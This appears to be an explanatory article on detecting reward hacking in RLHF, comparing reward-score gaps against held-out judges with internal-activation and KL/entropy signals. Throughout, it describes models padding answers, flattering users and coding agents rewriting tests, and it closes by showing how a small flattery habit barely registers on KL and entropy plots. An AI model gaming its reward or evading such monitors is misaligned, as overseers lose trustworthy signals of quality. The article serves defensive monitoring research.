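# Detecting Reward Hacking in RLHF: Internal Activations Compared with Reward-Score Gaps

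## How RLHF works and what can be measured while it runs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Because the scores only approximate what people want, training can lead to what researchers call reward hacking, where the language model produces answers that score well without being better.

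Reward hacking is hard to notice because the training score rises whether or not the answers are improving. One way to detect it is to compare the score with a separate measure of quality. Another is to look for signs of it in the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before producing each word.

### The three stages

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had already learned to predict the next word from a large body of text.

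In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, mostly written by people. The resulting SFT model is the baseline for the later stages. To build the reward model, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a copy of the SFT model learns to predict their picks. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the early recipe used about 10,000 examples for SFT, and that InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for RL. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, and RLHF is one part of a longer process.

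The reward model is a language model with a different ending. Where the original would predict a next word, a small linear layer reads the model's internal vector at the end of the answer and returns a single number. To connect that number to people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

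Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Subtracting one reward model's raw score from another's is meaningful only after both are put on a common scale.

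The RL stage does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the score minus a charge for moving away from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

In this objective, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer written by the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the SFT model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this movement. If the policy has become about 148 times likelier than the SFT model to write some answer, the logarithm is 5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that answer loses half a point of reward. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training when the proxy reward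 (the score that training maximises) still rises while true quality falls.

Most RLHF runs update the model with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an extra learned network to estimate how much better each token of an answer turned out than expected, and makes the better-than-expected tokens more likely. It also clips each update, which removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets that same score as its credit.

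### What reward hacking looks like

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by exploiting its flaws while the intended quality stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of an answer minus its proxy reward, and treats hacking as a systematic shift towards answers that raise the proxy and lower the true value. Hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones on the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward can score well on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the measure itself.

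Padding is the most familiar case. Human raters often find a complex answer hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then repeats itself and adds formatting and empty phrases. Wang and colleagues describe work by Singhal and co-authors in which answers grew steadily longer over training and length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains.

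Excessive caution is another pattern that reward models favour, along with redundancy, according to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Lambert gives the example of a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program. The chatbot refused, saying that harming Linux processes "or any other living being" is wrong. Lambert attributes such refusals partly to the developers' data guidelines and the instructions that chatbots receive at deployment, so a refusal like this does not prove that the policy hacked a reward.

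The best-documented case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Offline evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Such trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so part of the check shared a flaw with part of the reward, and comparing the two was very unlikely to expose it.

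Some cases of reward hacking are too small to stand out in evaluations or training metrics. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, but no evaluation collapsed and no training metric spiked. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favoured answers containing either word over answers to the same problem with neither. A single mention does no harm, so it is debatable whether quality fell, but as in more serious cases, the reward encouraged something its designers had not intended.

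### Learned and programmatic rewards

In all these cases the reward came, directly or through a model, from people's reactions or from an attempt to capture a style. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead be programmatic, meaning that code computes it by checking a final answer or running unit tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known example. For reasoning tasks, its developers summed two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. They avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen such models get hacked in large-scale RL.

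Programmatic rewards also have flaws. A checker that looks only at the outcome gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation, and a coding agent with access to its tests can rewrite them so that they always pass. Much of the 2026 evidence on detecting reward hacking concerns programmatic rewards and may not carry over to RLHF. An investigator can usually confirm that an agent rewrote a test by reading the code, whereas the padding and flattery seen in RLHF are matters of degree, and someone has to decide how much is too much. The training also differs. Lambert notes that many developers who train with programmatic rewards turn off the KL penalty entirely, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

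### From hidden state to next word

To see what there is to measure inside a model, it helps to follow one token (a word or a piece of a word) through a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Take the latest token of a half-written answer. The model looks up a vector for it, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as an addition:

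$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes the information already at the current position. Every layer adds to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state, and "activations" is a looser term for hidden states and other internal values.

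After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN is the final normalisation. As defined in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Before the scale and offset, the vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so LN removes the overall size of the final hidden state. Many models use a simpler variant, RMSnorm, which skips the subtraction and the offset but also removes the size.

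The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary would become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the answer and starts again.

The last layers appear to have a distinct role. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that, over roughly the final fifth of the layers, large updates put the winning token into a form that the unembedding can read. Much of the information is already present in earlier layers, in a different form. Readings from the last layer and the middle of the same model may therefore behave quite differently.

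### Four places to look

An RLHF run offers four sources of evidence. The table's cost ratings for the output distribution and both sets of activations follow Wang and colleagues.

| Where to look | What one can record | What it takes | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Proxy reward, next to an independent measure of quality | The answers and a second judge | Depends on the judge |
| Output distribution | KL divergence, entropy (how spread out the next-token probabilities are) | Token probabilities | Low |
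| The policy's activations | The size of hidden states, or the output of a detector trained on them | The policy's internals | Low for a size, high for some detectors |
| The reward model's activations | Answers that look unusual to the reward model internally | The reward model's internals | Medium |

The signals in the third row vary in how much computation they need. Miao and colleagues use one that needs little, energy loss, which compares the size of the hidden state entering the policy's last layer with the size of the one leaving it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a method that needs much more. It records activations from several layers at every token, passes them through sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express a vector as a small number of active features), and trains a classifier on the result. The fourth row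 does not apply when the reward is purely programmatic, because there is no reward model to inspect.

### What a good diagnostic must do

In a run that ends in reward hacking, almost anything that drifts steadily during training will correlate with the hacking, even the step count. A useful signal has to change in response to hacking but not to ordinary learning. Testing this requires a comparison run with as much training but no hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* partly provides this comparison, with one model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and a control fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. However, the two training sets also differ in other ways, so a detector could be using those differences to separate the models.

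The signal should also come early, before quality has fallen far and computing time has been wasted. It should require little extra computation, since an RL run produces a huge number of answers and having a second large model read them all would require a lot. Internal signals have an advantage here because the policy computes its hidden states anyway.

The last requirement is that the diagnostic play no part in deciding which answers count as hacked. Researchers who check only the answers with the strangest activations will find some hacking, but they will miss the hacked answers whose activations looked normal. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the hacked answers from their text. GPT-4 has no access to another model's hidden states, so it labeled the answers without using the activations, although the labels contain whatever mistakes GPT-4 makes.

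Given such labels, a detector can be judged by three numbers. Recall is the share of hacked answers that it flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hacked. When hacking is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 50 answers out of 1,000 are hacked, and that a detector flags 40 of those along with 95 honest ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but its precision is only about 30%, because 95 of its 135 alarms are false.

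Both numbers depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random hacked answer a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers trained models with a penalty on a detector's output and then ran 553 labelled answers through them. At the original threshold the detectors flagged none of the answers, so recall was zero. Yet one detector, scored token by token, still had an AUROC of about 0.99. It could still separate hacking tokens from honest ones almost perfectly, but it needed a new threshold, which takes fresh labels to set.

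## Comparing the training reward with an independent measure of quality

The most direct check for reward hacking is to score the policy's answers with both the proxy reward and a quality measure that training did not optimise, and see whether the two scores diverge during training. The score gap is the difference between them after both are put on a common scale.

The main argument for the score gap is that it measures what researchers care about, which is whether quality keeps up with the training reward. An internal signal such as energy loss can only correlate with hacking, and researchers still need an outside judgement of the answers to check that it does. With the score gap, they also don't need to know in advance how the model will hack the reward. A monitor that counts words will catch padding but miss flattery, whereas a good judge marks down both, though finding one is the main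 difficulty.

### The gold-model experiments

Tracking quality through a whole training run with human judges takes a great many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The policy never received the gold score, so they could use it to measure how the optimisation actually affected quality.

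They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training at all: the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. A larger n means stronger selection. For both methods they measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.) With the gold reward set to zero at the start, it followed two simple curves:

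$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the improvement diminishes. Each method and each proxy has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose an RL run has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The slope of the gold curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which reaches zero when $\log d = 1.5$. The gold reward therefore peaks at about 1.79, when $d \approx 4.48$ and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. Training beyond this point makes the answers worse, and at about 148 nats the gold reward is back to its starting value. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the peak would be at about 106 nats, with a gold reward of about 3.09.

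The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula cannot hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. In RL, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ but almost the same $\alpha$, so a bigger reward model helps mostly by postponing the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

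Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on people's choices. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones from the dataset. The models' win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula's logarithmic term.

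### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, supply one. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence in nats.

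The theory models the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A policy that may move K nats can do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, which limits its gain to about $\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons also limit the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed roughly $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ however hard one optimises. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6. Moving the policy much more than about 13 nats should therefore bring little further benefit, although the theory's constants are too loose to make this an exact limit.

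Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold gain that selection could reach among 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse. But $\log M$ without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better once the labels were noisy, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

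The formula gives someone monitoring a run a rough idea of when to start worrying, but it cannot replace the held-out measure. It concerns the height of the peak, not how steeply quality falls afterwards. The experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of existing answers, with no RL training and no human labels. RL also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats set for best-of-n may not carry over to RL.

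*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on best-of-n and related methods, found that reward hacking was more pronounced when a quarter of the proxy's training labels were wrong, and also when the proxy had fewer examples to learn from. Real preference data is noisy too, since human raters typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive, and the proxy and gold curves were much closer together. Most of the improvement came by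 the third round, but some overoptimisation remained with every design they tried.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a less encouraging attempt, in which the researchers retrained a reward model on examples of the exploits they had caught. The reward model's accuracy on the test set stayed about the same. The next policy's scores on a separate evaluation, MindEval, again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits in this run were new. Developers therefore still need to track scores on a separate evaluation after repairing a reward model.

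### Putting two scores on one scale

Subtracting one reward model's score from another's is difficult because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero and because the size of a unit varies between models. The unit depends partly on how often raters make mistakes. Suppose one answer is plainly better than another, but raters pick the wrong one 25% of the time. A well-trained reward model will give the better answer a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. If raters erred only 5% of the time, the difference would be 2.94, nearly three times as large, even though both models rank the two answers the same way.

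Researchers have made scores from different reward models easier to compare in several ways. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) subtracted each model's average score on a few thousand held-out samples, which sets the zero point of the scores but doesn't change their unit. Gao and colleagues shifted every score so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

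Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, use the simplest complete method. They express both scores in standard deviations over one fixed set of answers from SFT models. Suppose that on those answers the proxy averages 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and a held-out reward model averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After training, the averages are 10 and −0.5. In raw points the proxy has gained 8 and the held-out model 0.5, which looks like blatant hacking. In standard deviations the gains are 2 and 1, so about half of the proxy's apparent improvement also shows up in the held-out score. The reference set has to stay fixed because standardising the scores afresh at each checkpoint would make both averages zero every time and erase the gap.

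Win rates avoid the problem of comparing scores in different units. For each evaluator, the win rate is how often it scores the policy's answer above the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. Only the order of the two scores matters, so stretching the scale doesn't affect the result. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and a win rate that is already 95% can't rise much further.

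Wolf and colleagues point out that comparing mean scores can miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have a disproportionate influence on training. They standardised the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distance between the distributions rose again once the policy had moved far from the SFT model, even in later rounds where the averages had drawn close together.

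### A widening gap and a fall in quality

A gap can grow for a long time while the policy is still improving, as in the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, so we can assume that it gains exactly one unit for each unit of $d$.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
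| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 2.69 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.00 | 1.35 | 6.65 |

When quality peaks, the gap is already larger than the total gain in quality, even though training improved quality up to that point. Stopping the run at the first clear sign of a gap, at $d = 2$, would have missed about a fifth of the achievable improvement.

Some of the gap comes from measurement error. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise vary equally. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises true quality by only half as much as the proxy, because the other half of the increase is noise. The gap keeps widening as selection gets stronger, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly standard assumptions about the noise, such error alone cannot make quality decline. They attribute the decline they observed mainly to the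 policy writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

The results of Wang, Du and colleagues show a large gap without a fall. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps and defined a "capture index", the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not confirm:

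$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

An index of zero means the whole gain is real, and an index above one means quality has dropped below its starting level. The index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and the proxy. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later proxy gain came without any improvement in quality. The gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training in these runs. The researchers attribute this small loss to the KL penalty, and a looser penalty did produce a somewhat larger loss in an exploratory run. This still counts as reward hacking, because quality stalled while the proxy reward rose. Stopping at the plateau would mainly have saved computing time.

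Quality does sometimes fall outright. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72% and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Those figures put the final gold score at about 28%, only about three points below its peak, so most of the widening came from the rise in the proxy. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, a much more serious failure.

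A real disagreement between proxy and true reward is not always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies these errors by their effect on training and finds that some are harmful, some make almost no difference, and some help true quality rise. An error's effect depends on the policy and the training algorithm as well as on the reward. For example, an absurdly high score for an answer that the policy never writes cannot affect the policy.

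The gap shows how far one can still trust the training reward, but the decision to stop should rest on the held-out curve alone. *EvalStop* (2026) tests a stopping rule of this kind and finds that a downstream evaluation is a better guide than the reward score or the training loss. The rule ended only 1.5% of healthy runs early, compared with about 65% for a rule that stopped runs after a set amount of progress. However, these results come from a simulator whose hacked runs followed curves modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, so the rule only had to detect the pattern its designers expected. Real held-out curves are noisy, and their highest point is partly luck, so some decline afterwards is almost inevitable. For this reason, Wang, Du and colleagues smooth the curve before looking for its peak.

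### Checks for runs without a gold model

All the gold-model results rely on a reward model that is correct by definition. Developers don't have such a model in real training, and if they did, they would train on it. An imperfect held-out measure can still be useful, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the proxy.

Bai and colleagues built an independent measure of quality by dividing their human comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. With reward models of 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The method needs no new human labels, but each reward model learns from only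 half the data.

They also compared the reward model's predictions with new human judgements. Crowdworkers chatted with versions of the policy from different points in training and picked the better replies, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than these ratings showed. Much of the discrepancy came from differences in the conversations being scored, not from flaws in the reward model. During training, it had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the tested models from start to finish. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Two evaluators should therefore score the same answers to the same prompts, or the gap between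 their scores may only reflect differences in what they were scoring.

Another option is to measure disagreement among several reward models, which requires no outside judge. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only their random starting values and the order of the examples. When PPO maximised the average of the five scores, the variance among them almost tripled. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. One would expect this if the policy were finding answers that some of the models overrate. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the reward, the variance grew by only about 20% with the flipped labels, and the gold score ended higher. Combining this penalty with a small KL penalty prevented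 overoptimisation in their PPO runs.

Disagreement is easy to monitor and needs no human labels, but its level is hard to interpret on its own. The models in the noisy ensemble disagreed a lot before optimisation began, so a developer would have to track the change from the start of the run. And if all five models overrate the same answer, they will not disagree about it.

### Shared mistakes and biased judges

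The possibility that both evaluators make the same mistake is the most serious objection to the score gap. One can write each score as a sum of true quality $q$, a bias $s$ that both evaluators share, and an error of its own:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = q + s + e_{\text{proxy}} \qquad r_{\text{held-out}} = q + s + e_{\text{held-out}}$$

Subtracting one score from the other removes the shared bias $s$. If the policy learns to exploit that bias, both curves rise together and the gap stays at zero. A widening gap on the same prompts is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong with the proxy, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that the proxy is sound.

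Bai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so if those workers liked long answers, both reward models would learn to score them highly. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness, because thumbs-up clicks counted in both the reward and the test. Using different base models may not remove the problem. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores from reward models built on Qwen and Llama, two unrelated model families, but trained on the same preference data. The policy's answers grew to 728 tokens, and independent judges preferred them to the SFT model's answers only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on a single reward model. Longer answers had earned unconfirmed reward under both models, so taking the lower score offered little protection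 against padding.

Some evidence suggests that better evaluators can avoid the proxy's mistakes. In the same experiments, neither proxy distinguished factually correct answers from incorrect ones. Both scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about as high as answers that did not, whereas the gold reward, an average of two larger reward models, scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. A proxy also rated answers from a policy of its own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias existed before any optimisation and did not give the policy more opportunity to hack the reward. Measuring changes from the start of the run removes a constant bias like this. The finding about bias concerns a reward model and a policy of the same family, however, and two evaluators from one family might still share important errors.

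A large language model can also act as the judge, as GPT-4 did for Rafailov and colleagues. Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own writing, partly because it was more familiar, and favoured models trained on data from related models. The usual precautions are to choose judges from families unrelated to the policy, to use more than one, and to show each pair in both orders. Wang, Du and colleagues used two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of 444 test pairs. A Claude model agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one evaluator's bias, but the models could all share a bias. Only comparisons with human judgments, repeated occasionally during training, can rule that out.

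The choice of prompts can hide reward hacking as much as the choice of judge can. On ordinary prompts, the policies of Wang, Du and colleagues plateaued and seemed little harmed. The researchers then asked plain factual questions, unlike the prompts in their main evaluation. A Llama model trained against the Llama proxy answered 2% of them correctly, down from 35% before RL. It had learned to explain how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of cases, up from 83% and 95% in the SFT models. The researchers found these failures by testing for them with suitable questions. This weakens the claim that the score gap can detect an exploit without advance knowledge of it, because the gap can reveal an unexpected exploit only if the test prompts give the policy an occasion to use it.

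A held-out measure stays independent only if training doesn't use it. Wang, Du and colleagues tested what happens when it is added to the reward. In one version, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random 2% of answers and applied a heavy penalty if the proxy had overrated them. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20 and most of the gap closed, but the outside judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without any such checks. Developers who use the held-out score to choose among many checkpoints face a milder form of this risk, because the best checkpoint's score will be partly due to the evaluator's errors.

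## Watching the output distribution: KL divergence, entropy and length

KL divergence, output entropy and response length can be measured without a judge, unlike the score gap. The training loop already computes nearly everything needed to calculate them, so a developer can plot them for every batch and look for sudden changes.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, makes a strong practical case for watching such plots. The book draws on one practitioner's training runs on one or a few GPUs, and it reports that most failed runs give warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma considers entropy the most predictive sign and suggests deciding on limits before the run starts, such as stepping in when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL passes about 0.5. The book links particular combinations of changes to particular failures:

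| What changes | What it often indicates | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy slides towards zero, KL spikes, answers to the same prompt become identical | The policy has stopped exploring | 20–50 |
| KL rises and the text starts to loop, while reward holds or climbs | Repetition that exploits the reward | 50–150 |
| Median length climbs, while correctness stays flat | Padding | 100–200 |
| KL climbs without limit and held-out quality falls, while reward rises | Drift into flaws of the reward | 100–300 |

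A KL spike can mean either hacking or a collapse in exploration, so the plots narrow down the cause but can't identify it. Verma still relies on a separate held-out judge to confirm that reward and quality have diverged. The runs also used programmatic rewards. A catalogue of failures cannot show how often the same warnings appear in successful runs.

### How to compute KL and entropy

Nobody can compare the probabilities of every possible response, so developers estimate KL from the responses that the policy actually writes. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

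$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Averaging the sum over many sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate. The RL update already uses the policy's probabilities. Computing the SFT model's probabilities takes one more pass through a frozen copy, which adds computation only in runs without a KL penalty, because runs with one already make this pass.

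A single sample can give a negative estimate, even though the true KL divergence is never negative. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the SFT model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratio is 0.69 if the policy draws the first token and −0.41 if it draws the second. The average, 0.14 nats, is the true KL divergence. Many developers use a less noisy estimator that is never negative, $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the SFT model's probability divided by the policy's. For the same two tokens it gives 0.19 and 0.09, which also average 0.14.

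It matters whether a plot shows KL per response or per token, because a limit of 0.5 nats on the per-token average would let a 300-token response reach 150 nats. Gao and colleagues use nats per response for the KL values at which gold reward peaked.

Entropy needs only the policy's own probabilities. For the next token, it is

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\log p(a)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give an entropy of 0.83 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. The usual plot averages this figure over all the tokens in a batch. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, low entropy means that the model finds its own continuations predictable, which does not make them right.

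### A cheap exploit

Suppose that the SFT model starts its closing sentence with a certain flattering word 1% of the time, and that the reward model overrates answers containing this word. RL raises the word's probability to 99% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence at that position is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 4.5\ \text{nats}$$

Over a 300-token response, this averages 0.015 nats per token. If useful learning has already moved the policy by 20 nats, the average rises from 0.067 to 0.082. This increase is easy to miss on a noisy plot, even though nearly every answer now ends in flattery. A longer phrase may not add much more KL divergence than its first word, because the SFT model would often finish the phrase the same way once it had started.

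Entropy gives even less warning. If the choice is between two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.056 nats both before and after the shift, because a 99-to-1 split has the same entropy whichever token is more likely. It peaks at 0.69 nats when the word's probability passes 50%, but this raises the response's average entropy per token by only about 0.002 nats.

The KL penalty does not rule out such a habit. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the SFT model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Raising the habit's frequency from 1% to 99% multiplies its odds by 9,801, whose natural logarithm is 9.19. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.92 is enough to make the 99% frequency optimal.

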